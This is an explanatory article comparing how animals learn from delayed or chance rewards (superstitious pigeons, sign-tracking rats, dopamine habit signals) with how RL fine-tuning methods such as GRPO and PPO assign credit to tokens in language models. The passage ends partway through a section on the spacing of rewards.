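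Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that the birds pecked because food makes pigeons peck, and a moment that predicts food comes to have the same effect. They acknowledged that this could not explain every case. In their view, reinforcement mostly selects among behaviours an animal already brings to a situation, and a separate theory has to explain where those behaviours come from.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, disagreed with both explanations. In their first experiment, four pigeons behaved almost identically, stepping from side to side, bobbing their heads and bumping their breasts against the wall that held the food. This pattern appeared within the first two sessions, and none of the birds pecked the wall. When they put the food in the middle of a large chamber's floor, pigeons circled it, much as they do when looking for grain on the ground. Timberlake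 and Lucas concluded that frequent food triggers parts of the species' normal search for food, and that the surroundings determine which parts appear.

They also rewarded two birds for pecking and two for turning before switching to free food, so that the food would be more likely to coincide with those behaviours. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) recount in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* that the birds still tended towards the same behaviour at the wall. In many other experiments, pigeons that had learned to peck a key for food pecked much less once the food was free, often almost stopping. People aren't especially prone to such rituals either. In a study by Ono, only three of 20 students developed a consistent one.

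Researchers who measured many behaviours systematically found that the rituals of regularly fed pigeons take fairly predictable forms. Skinner never gave up the original claim, insisting in *Upon Further Reflection* that a pigeon fed every 20 seconds soon shows a ritual "of unpredictable topography", meaning that nobody can predict its form.

A more recent experiment by Tang and colleagues in effect tested Skinner's account. Once their mice were often making a rewarded movement, the researchers delivered the same average number of dopamine stimulations at random times. Some must have followed the movement by chance, which on Skinner's account might have kept it going. Instead, the mice made the movement less often, and it recovered when the researchers made the stimulation depend on it again. Chance rewards can for a while strengthen a behaviour that didn't cause them, but there is little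 evidence that they maintain a habit for long.

### Cues that become attractive

Some useless behaviour is much harder to remove. If a key lights up for a few seconds before food arrives, a hungry pigeon soon starts pecking the key, although the food would come anyway. Staddon and Simmelhag describe an experiment by Williams and Williams in which pigeons went on pecking even when each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food.

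Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, showed each pigeon a red key on some trials, when pecking cancelled the food, and a white key on others, when pecking made no difference. They matched how often food came with each colour. The pigeons were sensitive to the penalty, but it did not eliminate their pecking.

This attraction to a cue is called sign-tracking. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, studied it in two lines of rats, one bred to move around more in a new place and the other to move around less. A lever appeared for eight seconds, and then food dropped into a tray elsewhere. Rats from the more active line rushed to the lever, while those from the other line went to the tray and waited, which is called goal-tracking. Both lines learned at the same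 rate, so the lever predicted food equally well for both. But when the rats could make the lever appear, without food, by poking their noses into a hole, the sign-trackers poked their noses in more often.

The two kinds of rat also had different dopamine responses. In sign-trackers, the response to the lever grew and the response to food shrank, as temporal-difference learning predicts. Goal-trackers had also learned that the lever signalled food, but their response to food stayed high. Ordinary laboratory rats showed the same division, so selective breeding did not create it.

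Flagel and colleagues then trained rats for seven sessions on a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. In an eighth session without the drug, the sign-trackers behaved as if they had learned nothing, while the goal-trackers went straight to the tray. The researchers concluded that dopamine makes a cue attractive, and that an animal can learn what the cue predicts without it. A later paper, *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* (2019), complicates this conclusion. It reported that blocking D1 dopamine receptors impaired the learning of both sign-tracking and goal-tracking, while blocking D2 receptors impaired only the learning of sign-tracking. The 2026 review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* still favours the view that dopamine makes cues attractive, partly because silencing dopamine neurons while the cue is present disrupts sign-tracking but not goal-tracking.

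Sign-tracking may also continue after the animal stops wanting the reward. Researchers test this by devaluation, for instance by letting a rat eat its fill of the food before the cue appears. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) reports that devaluation reduced goal-tracking but not sign-tracking, though *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* (2019) notes that other researchers have disputed such results. The division between sign-trackers and goal-trackers also isn't fixed. Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, point out that with long training goal-trackers also start to direct more of their behaviour at the lever.

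### Habits that strengthen through repetition

The dopamine signals described so far reflect reward or the prediction of it. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) reports a dopamine signal that reinforces an action simply because the animal took it. The signal is "value-free" in that it does not depend on reward. Mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, which indicated whether to go left or right for a drink. In the tail (rear end) of the striatum, dopamine on one side of the brain rose when the mouse moved towards the other side, and it did not respond to the size of the reward.

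The signal behaved like an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its habits predicted that action. It shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with unfamiliar noise, the same movement produced a larger signal again.

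A simple version of the rule shows what such a signal can and cannot teach. Let p be how strongly a high tone predicts going left. After each high tone, p changes by

α(a − p)

where a is 1 if the mouse goes left and 0 if it goes right, and α is the learning rate. Suppose p is 0.5 and α is 0.1. If the mouse chooses at random, p rises by 0.05 on half the trials and falls by 0.05 on the other half, so on average nothing changes. If reward has already taught the mouse to go left 80% of the time, p rises by an average of 0.03 per trial, and it continues to rise until it reaches about 0.8. Repetition can therefore entrench a preference, but something else has to create it.

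The researchers' own model worked this way. It could not learn the task from repetition alone, but it learned faster from repetition and reward together than from reward alone. The results in mice were consistent with the model. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but it increasingly disrupted the choices of mice that were more than about 65% correct. When the researchers boosted the dopamine signal as mice made a choice, the mice became biased towards repeating that choice in later trials. The mice did not seek out places where they received the stimulation, so it was apparently not rewarding in itself.

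The same region also responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues do not yet know how the two kinds of signal fit together. Their experiments also did not establish how long such a habit lasts once the reward has gone. They cite work on the corresponding region in primates, where learned links between a stimulus and an action lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement.

### What wears off and what remains

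When Tang and colleagues turned off the laser, the mice gradually stopped favouring the chosen movement. They still made it in occasional bursts, which may be why it returned so quickly when the laser came back on. When the researchers rewarded a very different movement instead, the first stimulations briefly revived the old one, but it then fell back to its original frequency. The mice evidently kept some of what they had learned about a movement after they stopped favouring it.

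Early in learning, an action can gain strength because it resembles the one that produced the reward or because it came shortly before the reward, whether or not it helped. With more experience, a useless action loses most of this added strength if it often occurs without reward or if reward often comes without it. A useless response can still persist if a cue that reliably predicts reward keeps triggering it, as with the pigeons that kept pecking even though pecking lost them food. Repetition may also preserve a response after the reason for it is gone, though the evidence in mice is so far indirect.

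## How RL fine-tuning assigns credit to tokens

Most RL fine-tuning of language models handles delayed reward by comparing the score of a whole attempt with a baseline and applying the difference to every token, whether that token was the decisive step or filler. This works on average because, over many attempts, it strengthens only what tends to accompany success. But any single update is noisy, and the noise grows with the length of the attempt. Methods with a critic can give different tokens different amounts of credit, but accurate critics have been hard to train.

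### The policy-gradient update

Suppose a model writes a response y with probability π(y), and the response earns a score R(y). Summed over all possible responses, the average score is

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

Training aims to raise J, so it has to find out how J changes when the model's weights change slightly. That rate of change is the gradient, written ∇. The score of a given response does not depend on the weights, but its probability does, so

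∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

There are far too many possible responses to add this up directly. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), so we can write π(y) ∇ log π(y) in place of ∇π(y):

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y)

This is an average over the model's own responses, so the training software can estimate it by sampling responses, scoring them, and averaging R(y) ∇ log π(y). The estimate requires no information about how the scoring program works.

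Two more steps give the usual rule. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. And subtracting a baseline b from every score leaves the average unchanged, because probabilities always add up to 1 and the average of ∇ log π(y) is therefore zero. A good baseline makes the estimate less noisy, as long as it does not depend on the response it is compared with. For one sampled response, the change in the weights is then

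Δw = η (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

Here η is the learning rate, yₜ is the token at position t, and sₜ is the prompt plus everything written before that token. The difference R − b is the advantage.

Rules of this form go back to *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992). Williams called the gradient of the log probability the "characteristic eligibility" and showed that, for a simple unit that switches on with probability p, the eligibility of a connection is (y − p)x. Here x is the input through the connection, and y is 1 if the unit switched on and 0 if it did not. The change in the connection is therefore the product of the sender's activity, the receiver's departure from its expected activity, and a reward signal that is the same for every connection. This has the same form as the three-factor rule proposed for synapses.

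When the reward comes only at the end of an episode, the rule adds up each connection's eligibilities throughout the episode. This requires only one running total per connection, which does not fade. Williams found this version especially slow in simulations, which did not surprise him because it works by "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

In a language model, the only random step is the choice of each token, and the network's internal calculations are deterministic. Williams also covered this case and showed that backpropagation can compute the eligibility of every weight that contributes to a randomly chosen output.

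### Why near-certain tokens barely move

Before each token, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a standard formula turns these into probabilities:

pₐ = exp(zₐ) / Σ exp(z)

The logarithm of pₐ is zₐ minus the logarithm of the sum. If the model picks token a, the eligibility of a's logit is 1 − pₐ, and the eligibility of any other token's logit is minus that token's probability. With an advantage of 1, the chosen token's logit gets a push of 0.8 if the token's probability was 0.2, and a push of 0.01 if it was 0.99.

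Training can therefore change the probabilities of tokens by different amounts even when they receive equal credit. The largest changes come where the model could easily have written something else. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, complain that training updates filler such as "Let me think" just as strongly as a crucial sum such as "23 + 45 = 68". Both do receive the same advantage, but training hardly changes the probability of tokens the model was almost certain to write, whether they are the filler or the "68".

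The relation holds approximately for the whole network as well as for the logits. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) shows through measurements that the size of the gradient across all the weights is roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability. The paper treats this as a problem because a few unlikely tokens can dominate an update averaged over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

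Common training methods use each batch of responses for several updates. To keep the model from moving too far on old data, many of these methods use clipping, which compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it and stops pushing once the ratio has changed by more than a set amount, often 20%. The ratios vary more for unlikely tokens, so those tokens are clipped more often. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics, unlikely tokens had much larger gradients while the data were fresh, but likely tokens dominated once the data were stale.

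### One advantage for the whole attempt

The update needs a baseline, and a popular way to get one is to have the model attempt the same problem several times. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method as group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, which score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the (population) standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failed attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage (*Token Hidden Reward*, 2025). So a mistake that the model later corrected in the successful attempt gets +1.73, and a sound step in a failed attempt gets −0.58.

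If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other attempts at the same problem, developers often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than with other methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

GRPO is attractive mainly because it needs no critic, which would often be a second large network to store and train. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that critic-free methods dominate current practice. Nearly all methods assign credit based on the final outcome of an attempt, not on estimates made along the way.

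### PPO and its critic

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an older method that does train a critic. Developers of language models usually turn off discounting, setting γ to 1, so in a task that the model either passes or fails the critic's estimate is simply the chance that the response will end up correct. At each token, PPO calculates the same error as temporal-difference learning:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

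Since the reward r is zero until the end, the error at most tokens is just the change in the estimated chance of success. The advantage of a token then combines its own error with all the later ones, which count for less the further away they are:

Aₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

λ is usually set to 0.95. Only the final error contains the actual reward, and its weight is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 for a token 20 places earlier and 0.006 for one 100 places earlier. In a response thousands of tokens long, the reward therefore has almost no direct effect on the early tokens.

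An accurate critic can still get credit to them. Imagine a correct response of 1,000 tokens. The model starts with a 25% chance of success, token 100 commits it to a good method and raises the chance to 75%, and nothing changes again until the last token completes the right answer. Subtracting a group average of 0.25 gives every token 0.75. With a critic, the credit depends on λ and on the critic's accuracy:

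| Token | Group average only | Accurate critic, λ = 1 | Accurate critic, λ = 0.95 | Critic stuck at 25%, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (routine) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 100 (decisive) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 500 (routine) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 980 (routine) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

With an accurate critic and λ at 0.95, the decisive token (token 100) gets far more credit than the others, although the reward comes 900 tokens later. This credit comes from the jump in the critic's value estimate at that token. If the estimate stays flat until the reward arrives, the same λ gives credit only to the last few dozen tokens, which had little to do with the success. With λ at 1, the prediction errors add up to R − V(sₜ), so credit reaches every token, but the decisive token no longer stands out from those before it.

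Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, prove that the same PPO update can be written as a sum over errors in which each error multiplies a trace:

eₜ = ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) + λ eₜ₋₁

Each new token multiplies the existing trace by λ and adds its own eligibility. The trace fades like the one at a synapse, but with each token rather than each second. At λ = 0.95, a token's contribution falls to 37% of its original size after about 20 tokens.

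### Why PPO failed on long reasoning

PPO worked well on short responses, but models trained with it on long mathematical reasoning got worse. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Soon after training began, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced the problem to the critic.

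One cause was how the critic was initialized. Developers commonly start it as a copy of a reward model, a network that scores finished responses. A reward model tends to score unfinished responses lower, so at first the critic's estimates rise along a response merely because the response is nearer its end. Each rise counts as a positive error. Early tokens received the most of this false credit, and Yuan and colleagues blame that for the shrinking responses.

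The other cause was λ, which also made the final reward fade by 5% per token in the critic's training targets. The critic's estimates for early tokens therefore depended almost entirely on its own estimates for later ones. As in temporal-difference learning, information about the reward could in principle pass backwards over many rounds of training, but this is slow and unstable over thousands of tokens.

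Their remedy was to train the critic alone for 100 steps before training the model, and to set λ to 1 for the critic while keeping it below 1 for the model. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on the AIME. Training the critic first raised this to 29.4%, and adding the separate λ values raised it to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, PPO with both changes scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%.

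The model itself still did better with λ slightly below 1, scoring 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1, probably because later errors add more noise than information. Critics remained imprecise even after the repair. *TPPO* (2026) argues that PPO critics still struggle to track how the chance of success changes over a response, which they must do to assign different credit to different tokens.

### Features that have nothing to do with reward

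If every token in a successful attempt gets credit, it might seem that training must strengthen all sorts of useless habits. To see whether it does, take some feature B of a response, such as opening with the word "Certainly", and suppose that a single logit controls it. Let p be the probability that a response has the feature. The eligibility of the logit is then 1 − p when the feature is present and −p when it is absent. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the average push on the logit:

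p(1 − p) × (average advantage with B) − (1 − p)p × (average advantage without B)

= p(1 − p) × (average advantage with B − average advantage without B)

The baseline cancels out of the difference, so the average push is p(1 − p) times the gap in reward between responses with and without the feature. GRPO also divides the gap by the standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this for correct and incorrect solutions, but the same algebra applies to other features.

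Suppose 10% of responses open with "Certainly", and these responses are right as often as the rest. Each success that opens with the word pushes its logit up by 0.9 times the advantage. Each success without it pushes the logit down by 0.1 times the advantage, but there are nine times as many of these, so the pushes cancel on average. The failures cancel in the same way. Uniform credit is therefore noisy but not biased towards features unrelated to reward.

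If responses that open with "Certainly" are right 60% of the time and the others 50%, the average push is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, and the model will use the opening more often. This happens whatever the reason for the gap, even if the model just tends to open that way on attempts where it then works more carefully.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a more general version, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For any fixed way of measuring a trait in a response, the change in the trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplied each response's probability. They tested this on a toy learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but another trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less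 common when it was negatively correlated, as the equation requires. In small language models, estimates from the equation also closely tracked the measured traits.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Training cannot make a feature more likely if the model never shows it, however much reward it would bring. Rad and colleagues similarly conclude that training can shift probability among problem-solving methods the model already sometimes uses but cannot reliably create a new one.

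### How much the noise matters

Individual updates can push a feature strongly up or down even when the average push is zero. In the group of four attempts scored 1, 0, 0 and 0, suppose each response had a 50% chance of containing some irrelevant feature. The average push on the feature's logit is +0.29 if it appears in the success and one failure, and −0.29 if it appears in two failures but not the success. Averaging an update over many problems shrinks these errors but does not eliminate them.

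Long responses make the noise worse, because an update sums one term per token and multiplies them all by the same advantage. The online note *llm rl variance* points out that the variance of a sum of T terms includes T(T − 1)/2 covariances, so in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the response's length. If the terms were uncorrelated, it would grow only in proportion to the length.

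Chance can also have lasting effects. Williams compared the simplest learners of this kind to a random walk between two barriers that stops when it reaches either one. Even if each step tends to go towards the better action, the walk sometimes ends at the worse one. A feature with no effect on reward has no such tendency, so chance alone could move its probability close to 0 or 1, where it would hardly change again.

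The assumption that the feature has its own logit is the weakest part of the argument. In a real network, many habits share the same weights, so an update that strengthens a useful habit can also shift an irrelevant one. A feature with a reward gap of zero could therefore still change, even though the reward doesn't push it directly.

### Where GRPO and PPO depart from the formula

The formula describes the plain policy gradient, which GRPO and PPO modify. GRPO in its original form divides the total push for each response by the response's length, so a long failure is penalised less per token than a short one. If a failed response has an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.00058 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.000058 for one of 10,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) suggests that this may partly explain why one DeepSeek model's responses kept getting longer during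 training, and reports that several public implementations of PPO also divide by length. Training could therefore favour anything that tends to make failed responses longer, even if it never improves the score.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem affects training. A success has an advantage of 1 when half the attempts at a problem succeed, but 7.9 when only one in 64 does. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. Including each attempt's own score in the group average and standard deviation causes a smaller bias, but *SocialRL* (2026) proves that, apart from an overall change of scale, this bias shrinks in proportion to one over the group size.

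Clipping can also favour tokens that are already likely. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 before the update stops pushing it up, but from 0.01 only to 0.012. This asymmetry might help explain a surprising experimental result. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 percentage points on a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. If the score is unrelated to the response, the reward gap is zero for every feature, so training should produce only drift. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses whether the asymmetry could account for the improvement.

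*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three competing explanations for the gains. One is that clipping amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the model had already been trained on the test problems, since it could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The third is that the gains depend on how strong the model was initially, because the bias from clipping is too small to act as a signal. The gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

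Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared training methods on the same Qwen model. Under random rewards, two methods that stay closer to the true policy gradient left its performance unchanged. PPO and GRPO changed it greatly, and GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another that differed only in the random seed. These results are good evidence that PPO's and GRPO's modifications to the policy gradient matter, and that a single successful run with random rewards can be luck. It is still unclear why random rewards can improve performance, but in all three explanations the gains come from what the model had learned before RL.

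### Finer credit for longer episodes

As an attempt gets longer, a single score gives less information about any one part of it. Zhang considers uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter responses, but agents now routinely produce between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens over 10 to 100 turns or more. By July 2026, Zhang had counted 56 methods for dividing credit more finely, over half of them for agents.

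Methods for assigning credit do not all measure the same thing. Zhang defines the credit of a step as the difference in average reward between taking it and taking an alternative from the same starting point. The credit therefore depends on the alternative, and the log of a past attempt may not be enough to calculate it. If something hidden affected both the agent's choice and the result, the log can be consistent with the step having either helped or done harm.

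The most direct way to judge a step is to have the model continue the attempt several times from just before it and several times from just after it. If six of eight continuations succeed from before the step and only two of eight from after it, the step was probably a mistake. Doing this throughout a long attempt takes a great deal of computation, so *FOCUS* (2026) generates new continuations only at the points where they should most improve a critic. With the same amount of generated text per training step, it outperformed both GRPO and a method that relies on repeated continuations. On one test of web research, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than with the best alternative.

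GRPO-λ takes much less compute. It keeps the fading trace from PPO but replaces each error with the attempt's GRPO advantage, so it needs no critic. Parthasarathi and colleagues found that it beat GRPO by more than 3 points on average across five mathematics tests, and by 4.5 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. But because the advantage is the same at every token, the method can only weight tokens by position. With λ at 0.98, and before any clipping, a token far from the end gets about 50 times the advantage, while the last token gets it once. A decisive step and the filler next to it still get nearly equal credit. Several other ways of weighting positions also beat GRPO, so the gains do not show that the method found the steps that mattered.

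Process rewards score each step of the reasoning as well as, or instead of, the final answer. In GRPO's version, described in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, −0.5 and +0.8, their tokens get advantages of +1.3, +0.3 and +0.8. The poor second step still gets positive credit because the third step was good.

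Human labels for step scores are expensive, so researchers usually estimate each step's quality from sampled continuations instead. Yang and colleagues cite research finding that these automatic labels are often worse than human ones, and that combining the two works better.

Other methods estimate importance from the model itself. Khandoga and colleagues hide a stretch of reasoning, measure how far the probability of the answer drops, and give more credit to stretches whose absence lowers it more. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the credit for an agent's step according to how surprising the step was under the model, compared with the rest of the attempt. Surprise is easy to compute, but a surprising step isn't necessarily important.

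### A critic that reads other attempts

A critic for a language model has to estimate both what would count as a correct answer and how the model is likely to continue. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, made this easier by giving the critic other attempts at the same problem, together with their scores. The model in training does not receive them. They checked the critic against eight continuations by the model from each of nine evenly spaced points in each of 16 attempts. An ordinary critic's average squared error was 0.17 in the first third of an attempt, 0.29 in the middle third and 0.05 in the last third. With the other attempts as input, the errors fell to 0.08, 0.12 and 0.02.

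The critic must not receive the outcome of the attempt it is evaluating. If it does, it can copy the score, which makes R − V zero at every token and leaves nothing to learn from. When the researchers tried this, the critic's training error fell to zero and its estimates became useless.

They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 attempts and tested it on the AIME problems from 2025:

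| Training method | AIME 2025 score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| GRPO | 19.0% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5% |
| PPO, critic that reads other attempts, λ = 0.99 | 16.6% |
| PPO, critic that reads other attempts, λ = 0 | 29.3% |

At λ = 0, a token's credit is only the change in the critic's estimate at that token, so it depends entirely on the critic. The ordinary critic did badly at this setting, while the critic given more information produced the best result of any method. At λ = 0.99, where credit comes mostly from the final score, the better critic made no real difference. In one example, a model makes a mistake and later finds the right answer. The critic's estimates give the mistake negative credit and the correction positive credit, whereas GRPO would have reinforced both.

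The comparison with GRPO somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because its critic had already learned from a large collection of earlier attempts. But the ordinary critic had learned from the same collection, so the gap between the two critics at λ = 0 reflects the difference in their inputs. The experiment used one small model, mathematics problems with right or wrong answers, and a critic that stayed fixed during training. In a longer run, the model's behaviour would change and the critic would have to be updated to match.

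## Which brain mechanisms have a counterpart in language models

RL fine-tuning has close counterparts to the eligibility trace and to the brief dopamine signals that act on it. It differs most from the brain in how the signal reaches individual connections. Other mechanisms that help animals learn from delayed reward have only weak counterparts, or ones that developers don't normally use.

| Mechanism in animals | Nearest equivalent in RL fine-tuning | How close |
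|---|---|---|
| Eligibility trace | Gradient of the log probability, summed over the episode | Close in form, but does not fade in GRPO |
| Brief dopamine signals | Advantage | Close, but GRPO computes only one per attempt |
| Learned prediction of reward | Critic | Present in PPO, absent from GRPO |
| One signal broadcast to many synapses | Backpropagation | Very different |
| More learning per reward when rewards are further apart | GRPO's extra weight on rare successes | Weak |
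| Many innate rewards | Several scores added together | Weak |
| Reactivation of past activity when the outcome arrives | Hindsight credit methods | Partial, and not standard |

### The trace and the advantage

The policy-gradient update has the same form as the three-factor rule. Gerstner and colleagues apply it to synapses that link "state neurons", which represent the animal's situation, to "action neurons", which start a movement. They note that some models of synapses leave out the trace's decay. GRPO resembles a model synapse whose trace doesn't decay during an episode and resets to zero at the end.

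Because this trace does not fade, tokens get no extra credit for coming shortly before the score. Mice at first repeat whatever they did just before dopamine arrived, but that is no reason to expect GRPO to favour whatever a model writes last. PPO could have such a bias if its critic did not detect progress during the attempt.

The boundary between episodes has no clear equivalent in animals. A rat's traces do not reset when an experimenter starts a new trial, so food in the new trial can strengthen something the rat did at the end of the previous one. GRPO never multiplies one episode's record by another episode's score, so an action gets no credit for reward it leads to in a later episode.

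A synapse has to hold its trace until the reward comes, because the activity that set the trace has ended by then. Training software instead stores the text of the whole attempt. Once it has the score, it runs the text through the network again and calculates the gradient, so the record does not degrade during a long wait.

The advantage resembles the dopamine signal because both compare an outcome with an expectation. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, the advantage is zero, just as dopamine neurons stop responding to juice once it is predictable. But GRPO's expectation stays the same throughout the attempt. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO compares late steps with the average score from the starting point, even if the agent's prospects have changed completely by then. PPO's step-by-step errors are closer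 to the dopamine signal.

Surprise may also act as a third factor in the brain. Gerstner and colleagues imagine a baby who happens to grasp a colourful toy. The baby gets no food, but the toy's novelty could trigger neuromodulators that strengthen the movement. Ordinary GRPO has no such signal, so the model learns nothing from an unusual attempt unless the attempts in its group get different scores.

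### A critic that exists only in training

Even developers who use PPO normally discard the critic after training, because the model does not need it to produce text. An animal keeps predicting rewards and learning from errors in those predictions throughout its life.

Training with a critic affects whether a language model can have conditioned reinforcers. Suppose PPO's critic wrongly raises its estimate of the final score from 0.5 to 0.8 whenever the model writes "Let me verify this", 100 tokens before the end of the response. The phrase immediately gets an error of +0.3. The average correction of −0.3 comes only with the final score, and at λ = 0.95 less than 1% of it reaches the phrase. Until the critic's estimate is corrected, training strengthens a useless phrase because the critic treats it as a sign of success. This cannot happen in GRPO, where training strengthens a phrase on average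 only if responses that contain it score higher. The animal evidence on conditioned reinforcers therefore applies more directly to models trained with a critic.

### How the signal reaches each connection

Gerstner and colleagues classify three-factor rules by how far the third factor differs between receiving neurons. With e for the trace, M for the signal and i for the receiving neuron, the rules are:

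| Type of rule | Change in the connection | What the receiving neuron gets |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | e × M | The same signal as every other neuron |
| Type 2 | e × hᵢ(M) | The shared signal, modified in a way particular to that neuron |
| Type 3 | e × Mᵢ | An error signal of its own |

In the simplest account, dopamine follows a Type 1 rule. In a Type 2 rule, the signal reaches only some neurons, or reaches each neuron scaled by a different fixed random number. Backpropagation is a Type 3 rule. It calculates each neuron's error as a weighted sum of the errors in the next layer towards the output.

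RL fine-tuning starts from a single number, the advantage, which is as unspecific as a burst of dopamine. Backpropagation turns it into a separate error for every neuron. Suppose two neurons, A and B, are equally active and receive the same input. A raises the logit of the token "left" through a connection of strength 2, while B lowers it through a connection of strength −1. The model writes "left", which had a probability of 0.5, and the advantage is 1. The error at the logit is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, so A's error is 0.5 × 2 = +1 and B's is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. Training therefore strengthens the connection from the input to A and weakens the one to B.

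Under a Type 1 rule with a simple Hebbian trace, both inputs would have the same trace, so the reward would strengthen both, even though B made the rewarded choice less likely. A brain could still learn B's effect if B's activity varied at random and reward came more often when B was less active. Learning this way takes many trials, especially if thousands of other neurons also vary.

A brain can strengthen activity that happened to accompany a rewarded action, at least until repetition corrects the mistake. Backpropagation gives credit to an internal computation only if it affected the probability of the tokens the model wrote. If a model represented the prospect of a high score but this didn't affect its output, the update would not directly strengthen that representation, though it might still change it through weights shared with computations that did affect the output. Turner's pizza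 example, in which reward strengthens whatever the person was thinking beforehand, may fit a brain better than a model's unwritten computations. Written reasoning is different because GRPO applies the advantage to every token of it, whether or not that token helped.

Brains might get some of the benefit of neuron-specific errors by simpler means. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* tested this with simulated networks of 5 to 40 units. A cue came 1.5 seconds before a reward, and the network had to learn how much future reward to expect at each moment. Exact backpropagation would be biologically difficult here because synapses in the cortex would need information about the strength of synapses in the striatum, and errors would have to accumulate backwards in time.

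The researchers replaced the striatal strengths with fixed random numbers, so each unit received the same dopamine-like prediction error multiplied by its own constant. Each update also looked back only one time step. These networks learned about as well as networks that used the true strengths, doing slightly worse with 10 units or fewer and slightly better with 25 or more. Both kinds did better than networks in which only the output connections could learn. Random feedback worked because the output connections gradually aligned with the random numbers, which made the feedback approximately correct. Sending an identical signal to every unit worked almost as well.

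This is encouraging for theories of learning in the brain, but the networks had to predict only one quantity, and their errors grew as the delay increased to 3 seconds. The result does not show that a broadcast signal could train anything like a language model. *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) discusses proposals in which neuromodulators act differently on different neurons. If these proposals are right, the brain's signals would be more specific than a pure broadcast, though still much less specific than backpropagation.

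### The spacing and variety of rewards

In the experiments by Burke and colleagues, mice learned about ten times as much from each reward when rewards came a tenth as often. Developers of language models set the learning rate in advance, and it does not depend on how long ago the last success was.

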